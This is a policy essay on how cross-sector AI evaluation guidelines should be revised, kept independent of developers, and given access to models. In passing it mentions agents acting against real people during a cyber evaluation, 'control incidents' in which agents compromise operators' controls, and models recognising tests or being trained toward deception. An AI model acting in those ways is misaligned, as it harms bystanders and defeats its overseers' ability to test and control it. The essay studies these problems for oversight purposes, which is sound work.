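Car safety testing has the best-known revision schedule. Euro NCAP, a European body backed by governments, motoring clubs and insurers, crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. It now revises its tests every three years, with major changes in 2026 and the next planned for 2029, and it publishes the procedures in advance so that carmakers know what they will face and when. Buyers need to check the year of a rating, because the same number of stars means more under a later edition. The Fiat Punto received five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, by which time the car had changed little but the requirements had become much tougher.

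Dated ratings would suit AI well, but publishing the tests in advance would suit it only partly. A carmaker that designs for a published crash test usually builds a safer car, whereas a developer that trains a model on published questions raises its score, perhaps without improving its ability. The maintainer should therefore announce the calendar, the methods and the types of task in advance, but keep the questions secret.

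Three years is also too long for test sets. Car designs take years to develop, while an AI company may release several models in one year.

### Numerical triggers

An event trigger starts a revision or a new test when a specified event occurs, whatever the date. NAVER, a South Korean internet company, combined a trigger with a regular schedule in its framework (NAVER, 2024). The company aimed to assess its most capable systems for loss-of-control risks every three months, or earlier if performance had risen sixfold. It suggested using the amount of computing as an indicator of performance, because larger systems usually perform better.

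The two parts of this rule are poorly matched. Ability that doubles every four months takes about ten months to grow sixfold, so the quarterly test would nearly always come first. Steady growth would set off the trigger within three months only if ability doubled about every five weeks. The trigger could still catch a sudden jump, such as the arrival of a much larger model, and NAVER's announcement described it as a response to rapid increases. But a maintainer who wants the trigger to matter during ordinary progress should set it lower or schedule tests less often.

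NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published in July, drops both the three-month interval and the sixfold trigger, and calls for "ongoing" safety evaluations after launch. Lee (2026) reports that the company moved its focus from the performance of models to the services that people use. NAVER attributes this broader shift to products that combine several models and to a new South Korean AI law. It doesn't explain why it dropped the interval, so outsiders can't tell whether quarterly tests were too expensive, yielded too little information or didn't fit the new approach.

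*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. The paper notes that without a change log, observers can't easily tell sensible adaptation from a lowering of standards. Frequent revision creates more chances to weaken the guidelines, so each change should come with a public reason.

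Other triggers rely on judgement. Under the EU code, a company must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". Unlike a numerical trigger, this wording can cover events that nobody foresaw, but the company decides whether the condition has been met and may fail to notice when it has. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Joint guidelines should therefore accept evidence for a revision from anyone, including academics, evaluators and users.

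### Continuous revision

Medical guidelines also go out of date, though more slowly. Shekelle and colleagues (2001) studied 17 American clinical guidelines, estimated that half would be out of date after 5.8 years, and advised reassessing guidelines every three years. During the COVID-19 pandemic, even a few months between updates could be too long, so the World Health Organization kept a "living guideline" on drug treatments. Its experts looked at new trials as they appeared and changed individual recommendations when the evidence justified it. In November 2020 they advised against remdesivir for patients in hospital. In April 2022, after new trial results, they suggested it for people with milder illness at high risk of needing hospital care, without having to rewrite the advice on other drugs.

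The most useful feature for AI is that maintainers can revise one recommendation at a time instead of the whole book. They could correct the advice on AI judges, for instance, without reopening the chapter on human trials.

Security specialists have another argument for continuous work. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of constant monitoring and updating. If no fixed set of protections can be complete, no fixed set of attacks for testing them will be either. This applies most strongly to tests of safeguards, where new attacks appear constantly.

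But continuous revision suits medicine better than it suits AI testing. A drug stays the same while evidence about it accumulates, so each trial adds to the last. AI companies, however, replace their models every few months. Doctors also mostly need the best current advice, whereas evaluators need to know that two models faced the same test. If the guidelines changed every week, hardly any two results would be comparable.

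Combining these approaches would work better than using any one alone. The maintainer would monitor the evidence continuously, revise the text on fixed dates, and use triggers to start earlier revisions for problems that can't wait.

### The case against speed

The simplest objection to frequent revision is its cost. The results of the novice biology trial came out about six months after the last model was added, and no maintainer could commission a new trial of that kind for every domain twice a year. Even simple questions need careful auditing, so maintainers can afford frequent revisions only if most of them are small.

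Companies also need to know which edition applies to them, especially when a contract or law refers to an old one. A dated reference names one edition, which gives certainty but eventually becomes outdated. If a law instead uses an undated reference, meaning whichever edition is current, the maintainer can change a legal duty without a legislative vote. A transition period solves part of the problem. If evaluators had three months after a new edition appeared to finish tests under the old one, developers wouldn't have to start again. Laws that need dated references could cite the principles and methods, which change slowly, and leave the test sets to the maintainer.

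Frequent revisions can also make trends harder to measure, even when evaluators link the scores from one edition to the next, because each link adds some error. If every link has an independent error of 2 percentage points, one link over three years produces a total error of 2 points, while six links produce about 5 (2 × √6). Retesting old models on each new edition would reduce this error.

The hardest objection to frequent revision is that it favours people who are paid to respond to consultations. NIST allowed about 60 days for comments on AI 800-2, 90 on the uplift draft and 39 on the taxonomy of attacks. A six-month edition with a 60-day comment period would leave four months for drafting, reading the replies and making changes. NIST's comment periods have also begun to overlap, so anyone who wanted to influence its work on AI between 24 November and 18 December 2026 had at least two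 drafts to read at once. A large developer can assign staff to this, but a university group or a small charity often can't. If the guidelines changed too fast for academics to take part, they would no longer be cross-sector.

Smaller revisions help here too, because it is more reasonable to ask people to comment on six changed recommendations than on a new 100-page draft. But some decisions, above all how much risk is acceptable, deserve a slow discussion however fast models improve.

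### An interval for each layer

Different parts of the guidelines need different revision intervals, because the case for frequent revision is strongest for test sets and weakest for principles and risk thresholds. The intervals below are judgements based on the record and the arithmetic, since nobody has yet tested a schedule for guidelines of this kind.

| Layer | Ordinary revision | Reason to revise sooner |
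|---|---|---|
| Principles | Every 3 years | The results gain a new use, for example in law |
| Methods | Every 12 months, one recommendation at a time | A new kind of AI system appears, or a recommended method proves misleading |
| Test sets | Check every 3 months; replace a third of the items every 6 months | Questions leak, many answers prove wrong, or the best models become impossible to tell apart |
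| Risk thresholds | Every 12 months | New evidence that the harm is easier to cause or that safeguards are weaker |
| Reporting forms | Every 12 months | An undisclosed setting turns out to change results |

If the maintainer replaces a third of the questions every six months, no ordinary question stays in use longer than 18 months, about as long as SWE-bench Verified lasted. Two-thirds of the questions carry over each time, so evaluators have plenty of shared questions for linking scores across versions. Because the questions are secret, the maintainer can prepare them without a public comment period. If preparation takes two months, model ability grows about fourfold between the start of drafting and the next replacement, assuming it doubles every four months.

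Human trials need a slower cycle. A maintainer could commission one in each main domain every year or two and use cheaper bottleneck tests in between. A large jump in scores on those tests would be a reason to run the next trial early.

The maintainer can revise the guidance on methods once a year because methods don't become outdated as fast as models improve. The formula for a standard error, for example, works as well for a model with a time horizon of a week as for one with a horizon of an hour. Advice on elicitation becomes outdated sooner, so the maintainer may need to change it between yearly revisions.

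Risk thresholds need extra protection because a developer whose model is about to cross one has a strong reason to ask for it to be raised. The guidelines could therefore allow the maintainer to tighten a threshold at any time but to loosen it only at the yearly revision, after public comment and with a published reason. Under this rule, a threshold that proves too strict could delay a harmless model for up to a year. That delay seems acceptable when the threshold guards against severe harms, but it would be harder to justify for everyday ones.

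Triggers for revising test sets should be numerical wherever possible. On a test of 100 questions, two models that score 95% and 97% differ by less than one standard error, so the test can't rank them. The guidelines could require a review once the best models from three developers all score above 90%. They could also require one when an audit finds mistakes in more than, say, 5% of the test's answer key, or when models do clearly better on old questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. Setting these figures before anyone knows whose model they will affect matters more than their exact values.

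### Emergency notices

Some problems can't wait for even a six-month update. When the AI Security Institute's agents acted against real people during a cyber evaluation, other evaluators with similar test setups needed a warning straight away. A one- or two-page emergency notice would name the affected recommendation, describe the danger and give a temporary instruction, such as cutting off internet access in a certain kind of test.

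The US government has already published something similar, though longer and less urgent. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), labelled version 1.0, sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The agencies expect the details to keep changing as new technical solutions emerge. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work, and a notice could refer evaluators to it.

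The same document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The guidelines could use this definition as a trigger, requiring the maintainer to decide whether to issue a notice within ten working days of learning about such an incident. The same deadline could apply to leaked test questions and to a newly discovered way around a common safeguard.

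Emergency notices are easy to misuse, so they should only be able to add precautions or suspend a faulty test. Each notice should lapse after six months unless the maintainer confirms it through the ordinary procedure. Otherwise the guidelines could gradually accumulate rules that were never opened to consultation.

### Expiry dates and validity conditions

With an expiry date, an old test drops out of use unless the maintainer renews it, rather than staying in use until somebody removes it. Each test item could expire 18 months after its first use. Evaluators would then stop counting it in comparisons, unless it was one of the few secret anchors that the maintainer had reviewed and renewed.

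The edition as a whole should stay in force when its revision is overdue, rather than expire in this way. If it lapsed because the maintainer ran out of money, any law or contract that referred to it would rely on guidelines no longer in force. Evaluators who use an overdue edition should have to state in their reports how long it has been overdue.

Test results also need expiry dates, because people find new ways to get more out of a model that hasn't changed. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as METR quotes it, called for a new comprehensive assessment after either six months' worth of improvements in elicitation methods or a fourfold increase in effective computing power. Microsoft planned to check its models at least every six months for the same reason, and OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do. Six months is therefore a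 reasonable default expiry for a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A finding that it has one can stand for longer, since a model rarely loses an ability unless its developer changes it.

An evaluation finding needs more than a date, because the system can change the day after the test. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to specify the system's version, the tools and data it can access, its permitted uses and the controls around it, and to apply only within those limits. They also want evaluators to reassess a language model whenever its developer deploys an updated version. Because developers make many small updates, guidelines could allow a short comparison test first and require the full evaluation only if the results differ.

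For the hypothetical test of software flaws, the evaluator might write that the result holds until 1 June 2027 for one named version of the model, with the listed tools and a stated computing budget. The result would expire sooner if the developer trained the model further, gave it a new tool or removed a safeguard, or if another team got a clearly higher score from the same version. Anyone relying on the result after it expired would know they needed a new test.

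## How can the people who write and apply the guidelines be independent of developers?

A maintainer that tightens a threshold or an evaluator who reports a dangerous ability can delay a product worth billions of dollars, so developers have good reason to want a say in both decisions. They already have ways to influence them, because they choose most of their own evaluators, pay many of them, employ many of the world's experts on frontier models and control access to the models.

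*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and money. Evaluators also need to be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue their work from year to year. For example, a university team that is free to publish its findings could still lose access to the model and be unable to repeat its tests.

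### Who chooses the evaluator

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each brought in outside assessors of their own choosing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

An evaluator that wants a developer to hire it again has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare the market for AI evaluations to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and securities backed by risky mortgages got the same rating as safe ones.

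An evaluator chosen by a developer isn't always compliant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but publicly stated that they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. METR's assessments are useful to Anthropic partly because outsiders believe METR would report bad news. Reputation will probably do less to protect evaluators' independence if dozens of lesser-known firms enter the market, since few people would notice if a developer replaced a strict one.

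The best evidence on what happens when somebody else chooses a company's auditor comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to submit yearly audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test alternative rules on a random half of 473 plants for two years.

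Under the new rules, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of honest measurements. Independent technical staff then repeated the readings at a random fifth of the sites. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures matched the repeat readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules wrongly showed a plant to be within the limit, and the new rules cut that rate by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The new rules also led plants to reduce their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly at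 the dirtiest sites.

How much of this would carry over to AI depends first on whether anyone can repeat the measurement. A second team can rerun a benchmark if the developer keeps the exact model version and the first team keeps its logs, so rechecking a fifth of benchmark results seems practical. Judgements are harder to recheck. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. A different conclusion from a second team wouldn't have shown that the first was biased.

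The market for AI evaluation is also much smaller. If only three organisations can test a model's biological abilities, random assignment would give a developer the same evaluator two years in a row a third of the time. It would still help, because the developer could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with more work. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory and backed by a regulator, whereas in most places an AI company that disliked its assigned evaluator could decline to take part.

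The experiment tested random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A maintainer that copied only the central payment might get much less than an 80% improvement. Even with all three measures, the gain would probably be smaller at first, because there is no evidence that today's leading AI evaluators misreport nearly as much as Gujarat's auditors did. The experiment is a better guide to what could happen once evaluation becomes a routine, low-priced service.

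Assigning evaluators purely at random may not suit specialised work, since a good tester of cyber abilities may know little about biological viruses. Kalkar and colleagues propose a committee to choose evaluators, whose members would serve fixed terms, disclose their conflicts of interest and step aside when they have one. Evaluators would bid with a detailed test plan. The committee would first reject bids that didn't meet its skill or security requirements, then compare prices. If several evaluators qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. A developer could object to the choice by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but couldn't name a replacement.

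### Who pays

The arrangement between Anthropic and Accenture shows that two reasonable definitions of financial independence can differ widely. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Anthropic will fund the evaluations directly. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet.

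Anthropic's own test is that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in equal yearly payments, each payment would be about 0.3% of that revenue, so Accenture could afford to lose the contract.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published a stricter test, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), in an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The test would rule out evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs, or that have other significant business with that company. It would also bar any payment that depends on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. It is the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming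 tool, according to Stanciuc. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture sells services built on the product it will evaluate, so a damning report could hurt its sales.

The Forum's test suits guidelines better because it covers money flowing in both directions, but it would exclude useful people. Faculty, the Accenture unit that will lead the work, had already worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic on safety, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). A sensible compromise would let such firms evaluate developers whose products they don't sell.

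Payment can also affect the test itself. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard original mathematics problems. Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's funding until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The following month Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, acknowledged that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying.

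OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said that the company had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems to check. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The December version was different and used more computing power, so this result doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the questions. But outsiders had to take a good deal on trust, which Epoch could have avoided by naming OpenAI as the funder at the start and keeping all the answers from it. Guidelines could require both for any benchmark they include.

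Some evaluators take no payment from developers but still depend on them for model access and computing. As of 2025, METR took no money from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepted free model access and computing credits. Adan and colleagues treat credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. In their study of twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing or model access never achieved more than partial independence. Researchers who depend on developers in this way may avoid awkward findings even if nobody asks them to.

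Kalkar and colleagues would replace developers' direct payments to evaluators with a pooled fund. By law, developers would pay fees in advance, based on how much evaluation their models need and how difficult it is. A separately governed administrator would then pay evaluators at agreed milestones, such as completing data collection or delivering the final report. Evaluators wouldn't earn more for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The fund would also keep a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. They base the fund on the US board that oversees company auditors, which collects its fees by law from the companies whose accounts those auditors check.

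A compulsory fund doesn't end the industry's influence. American drug companies have paid fees for reviews of their medicines since 1992, and these fees now cover most of the cost. The Food and Drug Administration renegotiates the programme with the industry every five years, which lets the companies press for faster reviews. An AI fund would be safer if a public body set the fees without such a negotiation, as the securities regulator does when it approves the audit board's budget.

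Until a law creates such a fund, developers could voluntarily pay into a trust that they can't withdraw money from. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on its platforms, with an initial $130 million over six years. The board's members have contracts with the trust, not Meta, but the board still relies on Meta to add money. A similar trust for AI evaluation would protect evaluators until the first payment ran out. It would be better if several developers paid in, because then no single company could close the fund by leaving.

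### Who employs the experts next

People who can evaluate a frontier model can usually get a well-paid job building one. An evaluator who hopes to join a company soon may hesitate to embarrass it.

Studies of other professions suggest that evaluators' moves into industry are a danger mainly when the new employer is a company they have just judged. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that credit analysts gave more favourable ratings to companies that later hired them. In contrast, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers who left the US securities regulator for firms that defend clients against it. Before leaving, those lawyers had on average pursued cases somewhat more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. A general ban on working in the industry would also block many harmless moves and make evaluation a less attractive career.

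The guidelines could therefore require a cooling-off period of one year before anyone who led or signed an assessment takes a job with that developer. US law similarly bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on the company's audit at that firm during the previous year. OpenAI's terms for its embedded assessors also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. People who leave a developer to become assessors need a rule too. They shouldn't assess their own earlier work, and Kalkar and colleagues would bar anyone from assessing a developer if they or their close family hold shares in it. The restriction on shareholders matters in AI because former staff often keep their shares for years.

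A whole organisation can have the same problem. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks more like contract work than outside assessment. Guidelines could require evaluators to disclose any takeover talks with a developer and to stop assessing that developer while the talks last.

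Evaluators also rely on people who still work for the developer. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

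Part of the dispute concerned contact with METR. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) presents the case as proof that self-policing is dangerous, but Koch helps AI whistleblowers and argues from their side. The public evidence doesn't show who is right.

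An employee who read both accounts would still not know which conversations with an evaluator were safe. That uncertainty could keep useful information from evaluators, even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. The guidelines could reduce this uncertainty by requiring a written agreement, before each assessment, on what staff may discuss with evaluators and through which channel. If a developer wanted to discipline someone over contact with an evaluator, an outside arbitrator could first decide whether the agreement allowed the contact. The developer could still act immediately to stop a leak, for example by suspending the person's access to its systems.

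The AI Evaluator Forum asks for similar protection for evaluators. It asks that developers not punish them for unflattering conclusions or reasonable choices of method, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.

### Who shares whose outlook

An evaluator with no financial tie to a developer can still share much of the developer's outlook. Kalkar and colleagues call this risk "ideological capture" and concede that it is harder to deal with than financial conflicts of interest. An evaluator who owns shares can declare them and step aside, but has no similar way to remove the influence of their own thinking.

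A shared outlook can greatly reduce the protection that several evaluators provide. Suppose each of three evaluators misses 30% of a model's serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 2.7% of the flaws (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If instead half of each evaluator's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, all three miss 15.5% of the flaws. Adding more evaluators with the same background could not bring that below 15%.

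Replacing one of the three with an equally skilled person who lacks the shared blind spot reduces the figure to 5.3%. Even a newcomer who misses half of all flaws would reduce it to 8.8%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a somewhat weaker evaluator from another field can add more than another strong one from the same circle.

Evaluators that are more financially independent of developers can be less independent in outlook. Accenture has close business ties to Anthropic, but it has seen how banks, shops and governments use AI, which a small research organisation may not have. The specialist non-profits have fewer commercial ties but are more likely to share the developers' view of which risks matter. A rule based only on financial ties would always favour the non-profits. A better arrangement would let an evaluator with business ties contribute evidence about how companies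 use the model, while a financially independent one wrote the conclusions.

The evaluators' own proposals raise the same question. Several signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter lead organisations that would gain work if every developer embedded evaluators. But the signatories also include Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, who have both warned of catastrophe, Joy Buolamwini, known for research on biased face recognition, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Their agreement on minimum conditions is some evidence that the conditions don't reflect only one school of thought.

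Geography further limits who can write and apply the guidelines. Adan and colleagues looked at three joint testing exercises by the government institutes that now make up NAAIMES. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on agents, researchers from Kenya, the network's only African member, built tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran any models. They could add content to an evaluation that others had designed, but had less control over what counted as a harm or how it was scored.

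The Forum's remedy is to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. Guidelines could strengthen this by having each team list the failures it expects before seeing the others' lists. If three teams produce nearly the same list, the maintainer should look elsewhere for the next evaluator. Part of the pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would go to training and to supporting new evaluators, which should widen the choice over time.

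### Who drafts the rules

An evaluator's independence matters little if the developer has already decided what the evaluation will test. In September 2026 OpenAI published a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with external safety experts, on what outside assessors should do. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the document's four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. The document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and a safety case as a structured argument built from such claims.

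These definitions are useful, and parts of the document are demanding. OpenAI asks assessors to examine whether its training methods reward deception and to "identify risks we may have missed". But when the company writes the claims, assessors can easily miss a danger that no claim covers. In the pilot that followed, Apollo Research agreed to assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. Adan and colleagues would distinguish here between authority over the framework, which the developer keeps, and authority over the content.

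Definitions like these can spread. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) in May, and its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the playbook as a contribution to common standards. When researchers criticised its November pilot as too narrow, the company replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it hoped to help establish them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That reply is partly fair, since somebody has to try things first. But if nobody else drafts an alternative, one company's pilot could become the industry's standard.

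A narrow scope can make even a mandatory audit ineffective. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have covered too little to change employers' behavior.

Developers have knowledge that drafters need, which is a reason not to exclude them from drafting altogether. The May playbook says that many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots, and it lists what evaluators of newer systems should disclose, such as the tools a model could use and the software that ran it. Drafters without experience of these systems could easily specify a test that makes a dangerous model look harmless. Developers' staff may also be the only people who know that a proposed test is impractical, or that their models have begun to recognise it.

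Medicine has struggled with the same problem for decades, because the doctors who know a drug best have often taken money from its maker. Neuman and colleagues (2011) found that 52% of the 288 panel members for 14 North American guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol had financial conflicts of interest. Eight of the 73 members who had formally declared no conflicts had one. Government-sponsored panels had far fewer conflicts than the others.

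Evidence that such conflicts change the advice is weaker than many people assume. Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) pooled the available studies and estimated that guidelines by authors with ties to a company were 26% more likely to favour its product. The plausible range, from 7% less likely to 69% more likely, is consistent with either a substantial bias or none. Limits on conflicts are therefore a precaution, and they should impose little enough burden to be justified as one.

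The US Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) recommended that people with conflicts of interest make up only a minority of a guideline panel, that the chair have none, and that funders have no role in the drafting. The American College of Chest Physicians went further in its 2012 guideline on preventing and treating blood clots. It put a methods expert without important conflicts in charge of each chapter. Specialists with serious conflicts could supply evidence but were not supposed to take part in the final decisions on the recommendations where they had those conflicts. The same arrangement would suit AI guidelines well, because it would let developers' experts contribute what they know while limiting their influence on the recommendations.

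### A committee of fifteen

A drafting committee for frontier AI could apply these ideas by giving members with ties to developers at most a third of the votes, and no developer more than one seat. A member would count as tied if, in the past two years, they had worked for a developer, held shares in one, or received more than a tenth of their income or research budget from one.

| Votes | Members | Tied? |
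|---|---|---|
| 3 | Staff from three different developers | Yes |
| 2 | Third-party evaluators | Yes, while developers pay them |
| 5 | Academics who work on AI, test design or statistics | No |
| 3 | Specialists in particular harms, such as a virologist, a security engineer and a psychiatrist | No |
| 2 | People who represent users and others affected by AI | No |

To adopt a recommendation, the committee needs nine of its fifteen votes, including at least six from the ten untied members. If all five tied members and only four others support a change, it fails despite having nine votes. If all five tied members oppose a change, it can still pass with nine of the other ten votes. Developers and paid evaluators can therefore influence a close decision, but they need at least six untied members to vote with them to pass a change and at least two to block one.

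Some votes need a stricter rule. Suppose somebody proposes raising the risk threshold for the software-flaw test from 85% to 90%, which would allow more capable models onto the market without extra safeguards. The tied members would present their evidence on the record, answer questions, and leave before the vote. The change would need seven of the remaining ten votes. The same procedure would apply to retiring a test and to setting evaluators' qualifications, where the two evaluators also have something to gain.

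Membership would have to change when members' ties to developers changed. If one of the academics won a developer grant worth a third of their research budget, the committee would have six tied members, and one of them would have to become a non-voting adviser. If a pooled fund later took over paying evaluators, the two evaluators on the committee would stop counting as tied after two years, which would free two places under the limit, perhaps for smaller developers. Government institutes could attend without a vote, since they test models themselves and have their own political interests.

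It may be hard to find ten members without ties to developers. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked at AI researchers at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. A lifetime ban on anyone who has taken such money would exclude many of the best candidates, so the rule covers only the past two years and exempts small sums. The committee could also recruit statisticians and psychologists who have spent their careers on educational or medical tests, since much of the work needs their skills more than knowledge of any particular model.

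The rule relies on honest declarations, and the medical evidence suggests that some people will leave things out. An outside office could check a random fifth of the declarations each year, as in Gujarat. These checks would not catch a member who was hoping for a job offer from a developer, so members should also agree not to join one for a year after they leave the committee.

Developers might object that three seats are too few, and they could ignore voluntary guidelines that they had little part in writing. The committee would have to assure them that it had listened, for example by publishing a written answer to each technical objection and printing dissenting opinions beside the recommendation. If a developer had warned that a test was unworkable and evaluators later found the same, readers could see from the record that the committee should have heeded the warning, and the committee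 could correct the test in the next edition.

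## What access must evaluators have, and what must be published?

An independent committee could write an excellent test that no outsider can run. To measure whether a model can find software flaws, for example, an evaluator needs a version that doesn't refuse the task, enough computing time, and permission to publish the result. Usually only the developer can provide all three. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have withheld details of their models from evaluators and given them very little time to finish.

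### Five steps of access

Evaluators' access ranges from what any customer has to roughly what a senior employee has.

| What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What a customer can get from the model with its safeguards on | Whether refusals hide a dangerous ability |
| An early model, through an interface | Problems that the developer can still fix before release | How the company uses the model internally |
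| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
| Internal documents and staff | Whether the developer's evidence supports its safety claims | Whether the developer has left anything out |
| A place inside the company | How live systems and staff behave in practice | Anything outside the agreed scope |

According to GovAI, most outside evaluations have used an interface through which the evaluator sends tasks over the internet to a model that stays on the developer's computers. This access is enough for most benchmark tests, and some developers have also used it to supply versions without safeguards.

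Even tests of a version without safeguards can give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. Evaluators can partly address the problem by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but only when that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR do this when it tested their internal models in early 2026, according to METR's own posts, collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

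Documents can expose weak arguments that no test of the model would reveal. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic shared beyond the public text, including an internal review of the report, the survey questions and five passages missing from the public version. A reader with only the public version might have suspected that the survey was weak, but would have had much less information to check that suspicion.

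### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit justifies. At the higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole company rather than mainly one system. The last column of the table below states what a reader could rely on at each level.

| Level | How the auditors work | What a reader may conclude |
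|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They test a particular system and rely heavily on the company's information | "This system had these properties when the auditors tested it, provided that the company told them the truth." |
| AAL-2 | They see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | "The company's main safety claims fit its records and practices, as far as the auditors could check." |
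| AAL-3 | They take still less for granted and cover the full range of systems, processes and risks | "The claims hold across the company, although the auditors cannot exclude a serious deception." |
| AAL-4 | They verify enough to rule out significant deception | "The company is not hiding anything that would change the conclusion." |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and describe it as the peak of current practice. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so every audit today relies partly on the company's honesty. Auditors should state this in their reports.

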